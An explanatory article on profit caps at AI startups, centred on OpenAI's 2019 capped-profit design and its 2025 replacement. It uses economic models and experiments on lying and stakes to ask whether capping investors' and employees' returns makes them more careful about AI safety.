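# Profit caps in AI startups: when limiting returns changes how investors and employees behave

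## What is a profit cap, and what is it for?

A profit cap is a limit on the total amount that a person or firm can receive from a stake in a company. Value above the limit goes to someone else, usually a nonprofit. The best-known example is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which capped the returns of its investors and employees in 2019 and replaced the capped stakes with ordinary stock in 2025. OpenAI meant the cap to share out money, but also hoped that people with less to gain from the company's success would be less willing to trade safety and ethics for profit.

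### How startup equity pays

A startup is a young company that aims to grow fast and often spends more than it earns for years. It covers the gap by selling equity, a share in whatever the company turns out to be worth. Investors, founders and employees can all be equity holders ("holders" for short), whose payouts depend on the company's value. To turn their stakes into cash, they mostly have to wait for an exit, which is a sale of the company or a stock-market listing. Between 2011 and 2023, American startups took on average about five to eight years to go from their first venture capital investment to an exit, according to industry figures cited in Gad Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), a law paper on the business structures of AI companies.

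Founders and employees mostly hold common stock, which has no guaranteed payment and no ceiling. Investors usually hold convertible preferred stock. At the exit, they can either take a fixed sum ahead of everyone else, typically the amount they put in, or convert to common stock and take a proportional share of the whole. Suppose an investor pays $10 million for 20% of a startup. If the company sells for $30 million, the investor takes the $10 million back, because a 20% share is only $6 million. If it sells for $1 billion, the investor converts and collects $200 million.

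Investors care about having no upper limit on their returns because most startups fail. A fund might put $1 million into each of twenty companies. If fifteen return nothing, four return $1 million each, and one returns $50 million, the fund has turned $20 million into $54 million, and more than nine-tenths of that came from one company. Venture capitalists call this pattern a power law, and they choose their investments with it in mind. Even firms that lend to startups commonly ask for a small uncapped stake, so that the occasional big success covers the losses on bad loans.

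Staff get equity for a related reason. A startup short of cash cannot match the salaries at Google or Microsoft, so it offers lower pay plus a stake that might become very valuable. Weiss told Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues on the podcast *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI’s Latest Corporate Governance Pivot* (2025) that the people an AI company most wants to hire can always go to a large technology firm or another sought-after startup. Equity also gives staff a reason to stay and to raise the company's enterprise value, which is what the whole business is worth. But the same stake that encourages an engineer to work hard on a product also gives them a reason to want it on sale before testing is finished.

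### The payout rule

A profit cap leaves the bottom of this arrangement alone and closes the top. Let *S* be what a holder's share would be worth with no cap, and let *C* be the cap. The holder receives the smaller of the two:

payout = min(*S*, *C*)

If the share *S* is larger than the cap *C*, the excess, *S* − *C*, goes to the nonprofit or whoever else the contract names. For an investor, *C* can be a multiple of the sum invested. An investor who puts in $2 million under a ten-times cap, for example, has a *C* of $20 million. If the share comes to $15 million, the investor keeps all of it. If it comes to $50 million, the investor gets $20 million and the nonprofit gets $30 million.

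The investor keeps every dollar of *S* up to $20 million and none above it, so the cap can weaken the financial incentive to increase *S* further. But it may have no effect on someone who never expects the stake to be worth more than $5 million. A cap is binding when it is low enough that the holder considers reaching it a realistic possibility.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, compared capped equity to a bond in Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023). He said an ordinary company's obligation to its shareholders never ends, whereas OpenAI's was finite and would disappear once paid. The comparison holds only for the maximum return, because a borrower owes a bondholder a set amount, while a holder of capped equity is promised nothing and can lose everything.

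### OpenAI's 2019 design

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. A nonprofit can make a great deal of money, but American law forbids it to distribute the profit to private owners. The law professor Jones gives Harvard as an example of a very wealthy charity in *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, an essay on OpenAI. Because of this rule, a nonprofit can't offer investors a return. Sutskever said that people who give to a nonprofit never see the money again, and that it is "quite a bit harder" to persuade them.

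By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power their research needed. On 11 March that year, OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which it described as a hybrid of a for-profit and a nonprofit. OpenAI said it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, AI supercomputers and "attracting and retaining talented people". The new company had about 100 employees at the time.

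Investors and employees could both hold stakes in OpenAI LP, with capped returns. OpenAI negotiated each holder's cap in advance, with a limit of 100 times the investment for the first round of investors, and any excess belonged to the original nonprofit. Those who came in earlier got higher caps because the company needed a bigger reward to attract its first backers. According to Sutskever, the founders' stakes were also capped, though Sam Altman, the chief executive, had no stake. Sutskever said OpenAI would become a nonprofit again once it had paid everyone up to their caps.

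The nonprofit's board also controlled the new company. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the company at any one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of people with stakes might conflict with the mission, including any decision about payouts. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. Because these safeguards were introduced together with the cap, it is hard to attribute anything OpenAI did afterwards to the cap alone.

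### Two purposes

OpenAI has given two reasons for capping returns. The reason it gave for the cap in 2019 was to share wealth. If the company succeeded, it expected to create far more value than it would owe its investors and staff, and it wanted most of that value to benefit everyone. Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, explained the reasoning on the podcast with Frazier and colleagues. OpenAI believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems generally smarter than humans, could produce more wealth than any earlier technology. Investors needed only a return good enough to make them invest, not a claim on all of that wealth.

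The other reason for a cap is to influence how people behave before any profits arrive. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI wrote that it had capped returns so that it would have no incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. It added in brackets that the cap was also a way to share the benefits. A later page on OpenAI's website, which Weiss quotes, said the cap was meant to get investors and employees to balance commerce against safety "rather than focusing on pure profit-maximization".

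The case for caps as a protection against reckless AI development rests on this second purpose, changing how holders behave. A cap that sends money to the nonprofit doesn't necessarily do that. If the cap is so high that no holder ever expects to reach it, it won't influence their decisions, but the nonprofit will still receive a large sum if the company does better than anyone imagined. A low cap could persuade holders to accept a slower and more careful release, and if the company then earned only modestly, the nonprofit would get nothing. The choice of recipient also affects the two purposes differently. If the excess went to the other shareholders, the capped holder would have just as little to gain from pushing for more profit, but the public would get no share, and the other shareholders would have more reason to push.

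As Weiss uses the terms, AI safety deals mainly with future catastrophes, above all the possibility that people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. AI ethics deals with current or near-term harms, such as models that reproduce social prejudice from their training data, or that collect and analyse personal information without people's consent. He adds that not everyone draws this line in the same place. The distinction matters little for a profit cap, because in either case a company can stand to earn more by doing something that mostly harms other people.

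### What a profit cap is not

Profit caps often appear alongside other arrangements, and people easily confuse them. When Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, he listed OpenAI's caps as one of several safeguards, along with control by the nonprofit, the directors' legal duty to its mission and a board with an independent majority. Each of these can exist without the others. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter in which former employees, law professors and AI researchers opposed OpenAI's plans to restructure, quotes Altman's list.

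Nonprofit status is the closest arrangement to a profit cap, but it is stricter because a nonprofit has no owners who can take a share of its profits. A capped company does have such owners, and it pays them like any other company until they reach the limit.

Giving outsiders control of a company's board changes who makes decisions but doesn't limit investors' returns. Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to elect a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority, and chose trustees with no financial interest in the company. It did not cap its shareholders' returns. OpenAI's nonprofit gave up its right to profits above the caps in October 2025 but kept the power to appoint the company's directors and to halt the release of a model on safety grounds, according to Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

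A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic is one, and so now is OpenAI's business arm. OpenAI's *Our structure* says every holder in that business has the same traditional stock. The corporate form does not cap anyone's gains. Hedley thinks the directors' duty is weak because, he told Frazier and colleagues, only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and they are unlikely to complain that a company has favoured them too much.

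A profit cap also differs from a voluntary pledge to give money away. A founder who pledges to donate most of a future fortune still has the right to receive it first, and may then choose when to give, to whom, or whether to give at all. Under a contractual cap, the founder never receives the money above the limit. Donations can also fall far short of what was promised. OpenAI's first supporters committed $1 billion, according to Weiss, but the Not for Private Gain letter puts the amount OpenAI raised from donors as a nonprofit at $130.5 million. The gap isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith, since OpenAI's plans changed considerably in those years. A pledge may also preserve or even strengthen the incentive to earn, because someone who wants to support a cause has a reason to want more money to give.

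In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Maroussia Lévesque (2026) compared several of these forms: Google as an ordinary corporation; OpenAI as a nonprofit, a capped-profit company and a public benefit corporation; and Anthropic with its trust. She concluded that all three companies resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes legal structure will make AI companies careful. But because she compared whole structures, her comparison cannot isolate the effect of a cap.

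### A test for caps

Weiss has made the fullest attempt to reason about caps separately. He is a fellow at New York University School of Law who studies how startups organise and finance themselves, and his paper grew out of his doctoral research at Columbia. He calls business structures that aim to put the public interest ahead of profit "Aligned Structuring", and examines three departures from normal startup practice, which are handing control to outsiders, capping profits, and choosing an unusual legal form. He asks whether governments should encourage such structures, require them, or step in when a company abandons them, and is sceptical of all three. In a short version for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), he suggests that these structures may be better at advertising a startup's commitment to safety than at enforcing it.

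Weiss argues that two companies are too small a sample to judge how well OpenAI's cap worked, so he asks whether the idea holds up in principle. He sets two conditions for profit caps. First, holders must take the cap into account, which means that they care enough about the money it takes away and cannot easily get round it. Second, the cap's side effects must not cancel out any extra care it produces. He thinks it is often unclear whether a cap at a given startup would meet either condition.

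## Why might smaller gains make investors and staff more careful?

Most people will give up some money to avoid hurting others, but few would give up an unlimited amount. An engineer might turn down a $10,000 bonus for shipping a product she thinks is dangerous, yet accept $10 million to ship it. A profit cap is meant to make her more likely to refuse by limiting how much she could gain.

In Weiss's reconstruction of the reasoning, investors and employees presumably have some prosocial preference, meaning they will give up some personal gain to spare others harm. But if the profit is large enough, or the benefit to society seems too small, they may chase the profit and disregard safety. A cap weakens that temptation by reducing the profit they can make. The argument also works only if investors and employees have some influence over the company, because otherwise their preferences would not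 affect what it does.

### A rule for the holder's decision

Suppose that an early product launch would make a company more valuable but harm people outside it. Let *h* be the most money that a holder would give up to prevent the harm. The holder supports the launch if the increase in his or her payout is greater than *h*. If the holder's share is worth *S₀* without the launch and *S₁* with it, and the cap is *C*, the rule is:

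min(*S₁*, *C*) − min(*S₀*, *C*) > *h*

Suppose a holder's stake is worth $50 million now and would be worth $80 million after the launch, and that the holder would pay up to $20 million to avoid the harm.

| Cap | Payout without launch | Payout with launch | Gain | Decision (*h* = $20 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $80 million | $30 million | Support |
| $60 million | $50 million | $60 million | $10 million | Oppose |
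| $500 million | $50 million | $80 million | $30 million | Support |

The $60 million cap changes the holder's mind, and the $500 million cap does nothing because the stake never gets near it.

The value of *h* depends on how much harm a holder expects and how much they care about it, so a launch that costs the public $1 billion might have an *h* of $20 million for one investor and zero for another. The $60 million cap changes the decision only for holders whose *h* is between $10 million and $30 million. A holder with an *h* of $5 million supports the launch under all three arrangements, and one with an *h* of $40 million opposes it under all three.

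The launch adds just as much to the company's value under the $60 million cap, but $20 million of the increase goes to the nonprofit instead of the holder, so the nonprofit gains if the launch goes ahead. If it also controls the company, as OpenAI's did, its directors have to weigh $20 million for their charitable work against the harm. They can't keep the money themselves, which should make the decision easier, but they may have ambitious plans for it.

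The example also assumes that the launch is certain to raise the stake to $80 million. Many business decisions could either raise or lower a company's value, and a cap can then lead holders to favor the wrong choice.

### Who would not respond

Some holders may not care about the harm. For them *h* is zero, and they will support the launch if it brings them any gain. With a cap of $60 million, they still support it because they gain $10 million.

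Other holders care a great deal but don't believe the launch is dangerous, so their *h* is also zero. Weiss makes a related distinction when he discusses who should control an AI company. Managers may release a harmful product because they profit from it, which he calls a conflict problem, or because they misjudge the risk, which he calls a competence problem. A cap can only help with the conflict problem. An engineer who believes a model is safe will want to release it whether she stands to make $10 million or nothing. One who believes the model will save lives may want to release it even at a personal loss.

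At the other extreme, a company's investors and staff might never accept serious harm to others for any sum. The company wouldn't need a cap to make them careful, and if it adopted one, it would still have to raise money and hire people on less attractive terms.

The rule also rests on the assumption that a larger sum is a stronger temptation. This claim about how people behave needs evidence, even though it seems like common sense.

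### How holders influence a company

An employee who owns 0.01% of a startup can oppose a launch without anyone noticing. Even a large investor may have no vote on product decisions. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's board had formal control, so what investors and staff wanted might seem unimportant.

Weiss argues that people without formal control can still have a lot of power over a startup. Venture capitalists usually pay out their money in stages, so a startup that is running low on money depends on the next payment. Other investors may take the first investor's refusal to pay as a bad sign, which makes that investor hard to replace. An investor can therefore demand a quicker release as a condition of further funding. Large technology companies have more leverage because they supply computing power and training data as well as cash. Founders and important engineers can also apply pressure by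 threatening to leave.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive. Almost all the company's employees signed a letter threatening to quit, Microsoft announced that Altman would lead a new AI team there, and investors reportedly considered writing down the value of their holdings to zero. The board reinstated Altman five days after removing him, and three of the four directors who had supported his removal lost their seats.

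OpenAI's profit caps were in force during the dispute over Sam Altman's firing, so capping returns doesn't stop investors and employees from using their influence. But the dispute is weak evidence of whether the caps made them more careful. It was about who should run the company, and employees could have had many reasons to want Altman back besides the value of their stakes.

Such pressure can work even on directors who care only about the public good. Weiss gives an example in which a startup's first product would be worth 5 to society, or 15 with an extra safety feature that makes it slightly less profitable. Without outside pressure, the board would add the feature. But the startup's investor threatens to cut off all funding, which would close the company, unless it releases the product immediately. The board gives in because a benefit of 5 is better than nothing, and society gets 10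 less than it would have with the feature.

Weiss then changes the numbers so that the product would do net harm without the feature (−5) and net good with it (+5). This time the board lets the startup close rather than release something harmful, and society loses the possible gain of 5. Only directors determined to avoid risk no matter what could resist every such threat, and Weiss thinks they would also do damage by keeping useful products from the public.

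This gives a company a reason to cap its investors' returns even if it already has a public-spirited board. If the investor had less to gain from an early release, they might never make the threat. It also matters whose returns are capped, because capping only the staff's would not change the incentives of an investor who can shut the company down.

### What economists learned from nonprofits

Economists and lawyers have for decades studied nonprofits, which face a stricter limit on profit than capped companies do. In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), Henry Hansmann asked why some businesses are nonprofits instead of having owners. Hwang and Lund, in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, call his answer the leading economic theory on the subject.

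Hansmann's theory is about "contract failure", which happens when people cannot easily check whether they are getting what they paid for. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives two examples, nursing care and donations for famine relief in a distant country. A donor can't practically check how much food arrives, so the owner of a for-profit relief company could send less and keep the difference. Because a nonprofit can't distribute its profits, the people who run it have less to gain from cheating.

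Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) built a simple mathematical model of this idea in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*. An entrepreneur collects a price *P* from a customer and then chooses the quality, *q*, of what the customer gets. Better quality costs more to produce, and the customer can't sue over poor quality because a court can't verify it. But the entrepreneur suffers a personal loss, which could be guilt or a damaged reputation, of *b* for each unit by which quality falls short of the ideal, *q\**.

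If production costs are *c*(*q*), the owner of a for-profit firm chooses *q* to maximise:

*P* − *c*(*q*) − *b*(*q\** − *q*)

The head of a nonprofit cannot take the profit home. He or she can only spend it on perks such as better offices, free meals and longer holidays, which are worth less than cash. Glaeser and Shleifer write δ (delta) for the value of a dollar of perks, where δ is less than 1. The head of the nonprofit maximises:

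δ[*P* − *c*(*q*)] − *b*(*q\** − *q*)

The head of a nonprofit gains less from lowering quality than a for-profit owner does, but faces the same guilt or loss of reputation. The for-profit owner improves quality until one more unit would cost *b* to produce. The head of the nonprofit continues until it would cost *b*/δ, which is more, so the nonprofit's quality is higher.

Suppose that hiring less qualified nurses would save a care home $10,000, and that the person in charge would feel $6,000 worth of guilt. A for-profit owner would hire them. If δ is one half, the saving is worth only $5,000 to the head of a nonprofit, who would keep the better nurses. Glaeser and Shleifer mention evidence that for-profit nursing homes used more sedatives, which are a cheap way to keep patients calm, than nonprofit ones did.

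A profit cap similarly reduces what a holder gains from extra profit, but only above the cap. δ is 1 below the cap, because the holder keeps every extra dollar, and zero above it. With a $60 million cap, the holder in the launch example gets full value from the first $10 million of the increase and none from the other $20 million, while the personal cost of doing harm stays at $20 million. A cap therefore weakens the incentive only for holders who expect to reach it, whereas a nonprofit weakens it from the first dollar of profit.

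Under the model, a cap may also work when holders are selfish. Glaeser and Shleifer's entrepreneur can be completely selfish, as long as poor quality hurts his or her reputation in ways that don't show up in profits. Similarly, an investor who cares nothing about the public may still not want friends and colleagues to blame them for a disaster, and that concern also counts towards *h*.

### Where a cap differs from a nonprofit

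In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the entrepreneur gives up profit because customers will pay a higher price to a nonprofit, which they know has less reason to cheat them. Employees may also be more willing to invest in skills that are useful only at that firm, and donors may be more willing to give. If the extra income is large enough, even an entrepreneur who wants only to get rich will choose nonprofit status.

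An AI startup may not get this reward, because many of the people it could harm are not its customers. Someone who loses money to a scammer using an AI model, for example, never paid for the model and has no way to pay its developer to be more careful. Customers might pay more for a product that is safe for them to use, and some engineers might accept lower pay at a company they trust. But nobody pays the company to protect everyone else, so it has less commercial reason to adopt a cap than a nursing home has to become a nonprofit.

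The model also implies that very profitable firms are unlikely to choose nonprofit status, because the more profit a firm makes, the more its founder loses by taking that profit as perks. A startup that expects very large profits from AI has a similar reason to avoid a low cap.

Glaeser and Shleifer add that nonprofit status is a useful promise only if the entrepreneur can't later convert the firm and keep the profits. The same applies to a cap, because an investor who expects the company to raise or remove it will already care about profits above the limit. Any OpenAI holders who foresaw the end of their caps had reason to care about the company's full value while the caps still applied.

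*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) disputes the theory behind these comparisons, arguing that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, because poor quality saves effort as well as money. The head of a nonprofit can't take home the money but can still benefit from the saved effort. In the nursing example, suppose hiring cheaper nurses also saves the head $2,000 worth of recruiting effort. The head's total benefit rises from $5,000 to $7,000, which is more than the $6,000 of guilt, so the nonprofit now cuts quality too.

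Nonprofit status doesn't guarantee care, but the money still matters. The for-profit owner gains $12,000 from the same decision, so it would take more guilt to stop them. A cap doesn't guarantee care either, because it limits only financial gains. A researcher with a capped stake who skips a tedious safety test still saves a week of work, and may enjoy the prestige of releasing a model first.

### Why strong rewards can distort work

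The theory of nonprofits is about whether someone will cheat, while *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies how workers divide their effort when an employer can measure only some of what they do.

Their main example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Tests can measure basic skills, but not curiosity or creative thinking. Teachers who get a bonus for high scores have a reason to spend their time on what is tested and neglect the rest. Some cheat. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students answers to questions on statewide tests to improve her own performance rating.

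In the model, a worker's effort on one task makes effort on another more tiring. The employer can encourage a task either by paying for it or by paying less for whatever competes with it. If the employer can't measure a task, only the second option is available. The value of getting one more unit of measured work is then:

*B₁* − *kB₂*

The employer gains *B₁* from an extra unit of measured work and *B₂* from an extra unit of unmeasured work. The employee drops *k* units of unmeasured work for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose *B₁* is 10 and *k* is one half. If *B₂* is 8, the employer's net gain from an extra unit of measured work is 6, and a bonus may be a good idea. If *B₂* is 30, the employer loses 5, and a bonus would do more harm than good.

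Holmstrom and Milgrom show that paying no bonus can be the best choice. They describe a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes. If the job is worthless without care, and an hour spent on care is as tiring as an hour spent on speed, any bonus for speed makes the builder put all the effort into speed. With a fixed fee, the builder has no reason to favour either and will divide the work as the homeowner asks.

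An AI company can measure product releases and sales fairly easily, but not the absence of a hidden danger. Unlike a sales bonus, equity gives staff a reason to care about the company's long-term value. Holmstrom and Milgrom use a similar point to explain pay at fast-food chains. A franchisee keeps at least 90% of sales and owns the future value of the business, so has a reason to look after it. The manager of a chain-owned restaurant typically gets no bonus for sales or profit, because one might encourage the manager to neglect the restaurant's future. But the value of equity in an AI company reflects harm to outsiders only if the harm eventually costs the company money, so large stakes can still draw people away from preventing harm that the company will never pay for.

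A cap weakens the reward for raising the company's value, which in principle leaves more room for safety work. But the comparison with Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed fee is loose. Their bonuses pay a constant rate per unit of output, so cutting the rate weakens the incentive for every unit, whereas a cap leaves the rate unchanged for anyone who doesn't expect to reach it.

The employer in their model also wants the unmeasured work done. The homeowner suffers if the builder is careless, so he has a reason to choose the right kind of pay. But a startup's shareholders may lose little when its product harms strangers. In that case they have no financial reason to weaken the staff's incentives, and the cap has to come from someone who cares about the harm, such as the founders or a nonprofit parent.

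Lower rewards for product work help only if people have another reason to work on safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so a builder on a fixed fee still works. Staff at an AI company might likewise find safety research interesting or believe it is important. If they don't, a cap could lead them to do less work of every kind.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing jobs so that one person does easily measured work for strong rewards and another does the rest. Instead of a general cap, an AI company could pay fixed salaries to the people who approve releases and leave the engineers' stakes uncapped. OpenAI took a step in this direction by barring directors with stakes from voting on certain conflicts of interest. But engineers and investors could still pressure the people who decide in all the usual ways.

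## Do people behave worse when more money is at stake?

The case for profit caps depends on larger sums being more tempting. In the rule for the holder's decision, the possible gain grows while *h*, the most a holder would give up to prevent the harm, stays the same. But *h* might grow too. A person who feels slightly guilty about taking $10 might feel much worse about taking $10,000, in which case the larger sum wouldn't tempt them more.

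Economists have mostly studied this question with games in which people can earn money by lying. The sums are tiny compared with those at an AI company, but researchers can assign them at random and so tell whether the amount caused a difference in behaviour.

### Lying for $1 and for $50

*Incentives and cheating* (Kajackaite and Gneezy, 2017) tested 1,200 people at a laboratory in San Diego. In the basic game, each participant rolled a die in private and reported the number. Reporting a 5 earned $1, $5, $20 or $50, depending on the group, and any other number earned nothing. If everyone told the truth, about 17% would report a 5, so the researchers could estimate how many people in each group lied without knowing which ones.

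The size of the prize made no significant difference. Kajackaite and Gneezy suspected that participants feared being caught, especially when the prize was unusually large, so they designed a "mind game" in which nobody could catch a liar. Participants thought of a number, rolled a die, and said whether the two matched. In another version, saying "yes" also deprived a second participant of the prize.

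| Prize | Reported a 5 (die game) | Said "yes" (mind game) | Said "yes" at another person's expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 25% | 32% | 28% |
| $5 | 29% | 47% | 29% |
| $20 | 33% | 41% | 49% |
| $50 | 23% | 49% | 49% |

In both mind games, people lied more when the prize was larger. In the first, assuming that everyone with a real match said so, about 18% of the others lied for $1 and about 39%, still a minority, lied for $50.

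Kajackaite and Gneezy explain this with a rule much like the one for capped holders. People lie if the gain outweighs their dislike of lying and their fear of exposure combined. A larger prize can increase the fear enough to cancel out the extra temptation. They suggest reducing the rewards for cheating when people don't expect to be caught. By that reasoning, a profit cap might do more to stop an engineer from quietly skipping a safety test than to stop a company from releasing a product that critics have publicly called dangerous.

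Gneezy and Kajackaite (2020) studied harm to others in an experiment with 600 participants. People earned more by reporting a higher number, and in some groups another person lost whatever they gained. This harm made people lie less when the stakes were low, but not when the researchers multiplied the payoffs by five. The result is close to what the argument for caps predicts, although even the higher payoffs were small.

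### Most experiments find little effect

Other results are less favourable to the theory. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) combined 565 experiments on dishonesty, covering about 44,000 choices. In 33 of them, researchers randomly offered some participants a larger reward for lying than others. The larger reward increased lying in sender–receiver games, in which one participant can profit by sending another a misleading message, but not when people reported dice rolls, coin flips or their own puzzle scores.

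Sender–receiver games are the most relevant to profit caps because they have an obvious victim, whereas the only loser in a dice game is usually the experimenter. Across sender–receiver games, Gerlach and colleagues found that each extra dollar a liar could gain was associated with about one percentage point more false messages, and each extra dollar the victim could lose with about one point fewer. People seemed to weigh their own gain against the harm, as the theory assumes. But lying didn't increase the most in the studies that raised the reward the most, so something besides the amount of money may explain the difference. The researchers also found signs that journals had published an unrepresentative selection of results.

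Newer work has not overturned the general finding. *On the robustness of monetary stakes and lying* (2026) repeated the dice game online with a broader group of people in the United Kingdom, and the stakes again made no difference, so the earlier results are probably not peculiar to students. Another online experiment, *High stakes*, found that cheating hardly changed even when the reward increased 500-fold.

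*High stakes* also examined what participants did next. Those who resisted cheating for a large reward later donated a smaller fraction of their earnings to charity. The researchers think people who have behaved well once may feel entitled to be less generous afterwards. Similarly, an investor who has accepted one expensive delay for the sake of safety might feel less obliged to accept the next, and a cap that made the first delay easier to accept could affect the second in unexpected ways.

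### The amount people earn and the amount they gain by lying

In one experiment, students lied less when more money was at stake. Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2025), in *Monetary incentives and the contagion of unethical behavior*, had 560 students in France play 20 rounds of a game. A screen showed each student a number from one to six, and the student could earn more by reporting a higher one. Reports earned between 10 and 60 cents in the lowest-paid groups and 40 times as much, between €4 and €24, in the highest-paid groups. Among students who had no information about how others behaved, the average share who lied was 32.5% with the lowest payoffs and 20% with the highest.

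But the experiment raised the reward for honesty along with the reward for lying. With the lowest payoffs, a student who sees a three earns 30 cents by being honest and 60 cents by telling the biggest lie. With the highest payoffs, the same student earns €12 by being honest and €24 by telling the biggest lie. Lying would bring in another €12, but the student may be content with the €12 earned honestly. *The relative and absolute gain of dishonesty* (Le Maux and Necker, 2021) suggested that this could explain why so many earlier studies had found no effect, since most of them also multiplied every payoff by the same factor.

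Necker and Le Maux (2026) then ran an online experiment that varied the amounts separately. In *How Absolute and Relative Payoffs Shape Dishonesty*, they report that people cheated less when the general level of pay was higher, and more when the gap between the pay for success and for failure was wider. They recommend paying a reasonable amount for poor performance and a fairly small bonus for good performance.

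This design is the closest to what a profit cap does. In the earlier example of a product launch, the $60 million cap reduces what the holder gains from the launch but leaves the $50 million that the holder would have without the launch. The cap narrows the gap between the two outcomes while barely changing the overall level of the payoffs, the combination that reduced cheating in this experiment. But most startups fail, and a cap doesn't raise what a holder receives when they do. Even under a high cap, an employee whose shares will be worthless unless a product succeeds still faces a wide gap between success and failure.

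### Lost wallets

The best-known evidence against the idea that people behave worse when more money is at stake comes from a field experiment, *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019). Research assistants visited banks, hotels, post offices, museums and police stations in 355 cities in 40 countries. They handed 17,303 wallets to employees at the front desk, said they had found them in the street, and left. Each wallet was a transparent case holding a grocery list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Most also held a key. Some contained no money and others the local equivalent of $13.45.

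Employees contacted the owner of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, where the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15, the figures were 46% with no money, 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one. When Cohn and colleagues asked 279 leading academic economists to predict the American results, only 29% correctly predicted that honesty would rise with the money, and on average they expected the largest sum to reduce it slightly.

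Fear of getting caught doesn't seem to explain the result. Security cameras, witnesses and differences in state law didn't meaningfully change the effect of the money. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it contained a key, which was valuable only to the owner, so they evidently cared about the owner's loss. In surveys, people also said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it contained more money. Cohn and colleagues conclude that the psychological burden of dishonesty can rise faster than the reward.

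Raising the amount in a wallet from $13.45 to $94.15 increases both what the finder gains by keeping it and what the owner loses. A profit cap lowers the holder's gain without changing the harm to outsiders, so the wallet experiment doesn't directly test the effect of a cap.

Still, they suggest that a cap could reduce guilt as well as temptation. If people judge themselves partly by how much they gain, an engineer offered $10 million to approve a dangerous launch might feel corrupt, while one offered $100,000 might see approval as part of the job. This effect seems less likely with equity than with cash in a wallet, because shares rise in value for many reasons and few people would think of the increase as stolen.

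### When the money matters more

Most laboratory prizes are small sums to the people who receive them. In *Hitting Rock Bottom*, Alfonsi, Bauer and colleagues (2026) studied 5,664 adults in Kenya for whom the money mattered more. Participants silently chose heads or tails, saw five coins on a screen, and then reported their choice. They earned 40 Kenyan shillings for each coin that matched the side they reported. Depending on how the coins fell, a lie could earn an extra 40, 120 or 200 shillings. The largest amount, about $2, was roughly one and a half times the average daily earnings per person in their households.

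The estimated share of people who cheated rose from 42% when they could gain 40 shillings to 71% when they could gain 200. The Covid-19 pandemic happened to begin after the researchers had surveyed a randomly chosen half of the group. They surveyed the other half during the pandemic, when median earnings per person fell by about half. The estimated share who cheated was 43% before the pandemic and 72% during it. It ranged from 29% for the smallest gain before the pandemic to 86% for the largest gain during it.

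Alfonsi and colleagues explain both results by how much the money meant to people. An extra 200 shillings is more useful to someone who has just lost half their income. Before taking the crisis into account, the researchers also found that poorer participants cheated more, even after controlling for other differences between them. This is good evidence that people respond to money they need, but it's less clear what it implies for a rich venture capitalist, to whom another $10 million may matter very little.

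Researchers have used television game shows to study larger sums. In the final round of the British show *Golden Balls*, two contestants each secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both chose "split", they shared it. If only one chose "steal", that contestant took everything, and if both did, neither got anything. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) analysed the choices of 574 finalists. The jackpots ranged from a few dollars to about $175,000 and averaged more than $20,000.

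Overall, 53% of contestants chose to split. The share fell as the jackpot grew, then levelled off at around 45% for medium and large jackpots, so a contestant playing for $100,000 was about as likely to split as one playing for $20,000. The show is an imperfect test of greed because the contestants were on television, the rules allowed stealing, and each had reason to worry that the other would steal.

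van den Assem and colleagues also found that contestants judged a jackpot against what it could have been. A sum that most people would consider large seemed like "peanuts" if the contestants had just missed a much bigger one. An AI researcher who imagines a stake worth $1 billion might likewise find it easy to sacrifice $5 million for safety. If a cap made the billion impossible, the $5 million might start to look important. Nobody has tested whether caps have this effect.

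### What investors will give up

In most of these experiments, one person makes one decision, but shareholders usually decide together. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue that deciding together weakens shareholders' consciences. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains their theory that shareholders care about harm only to the extent that they feel responsible for it.

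Suppose a bidder offers to buy a clean company and plans to make it more profitable by polluting. One small shareholder would give up $500 to prevent the pollution, and the bidder offers her $50 more than her shares are worth. If the decision were hers alone, she would refuse. But if there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that her shares will decide the outcome, refusing costs her $50 and prevents an average of 50 cents' worth of harm, so she sells. Thousands of other shareholders make the same calculation, and the bidder wins even though each of them would have paid to stop the pollution.

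The calculation depends on her getting the $50 whatever the others do. In an ordinary vote on whether to pollute, she would receive the extra profit only if the group voted to pollute. Her vote would then be as unlikely to affect her profit as to affect the harm, so she would expect to lose little money by following her conscience.

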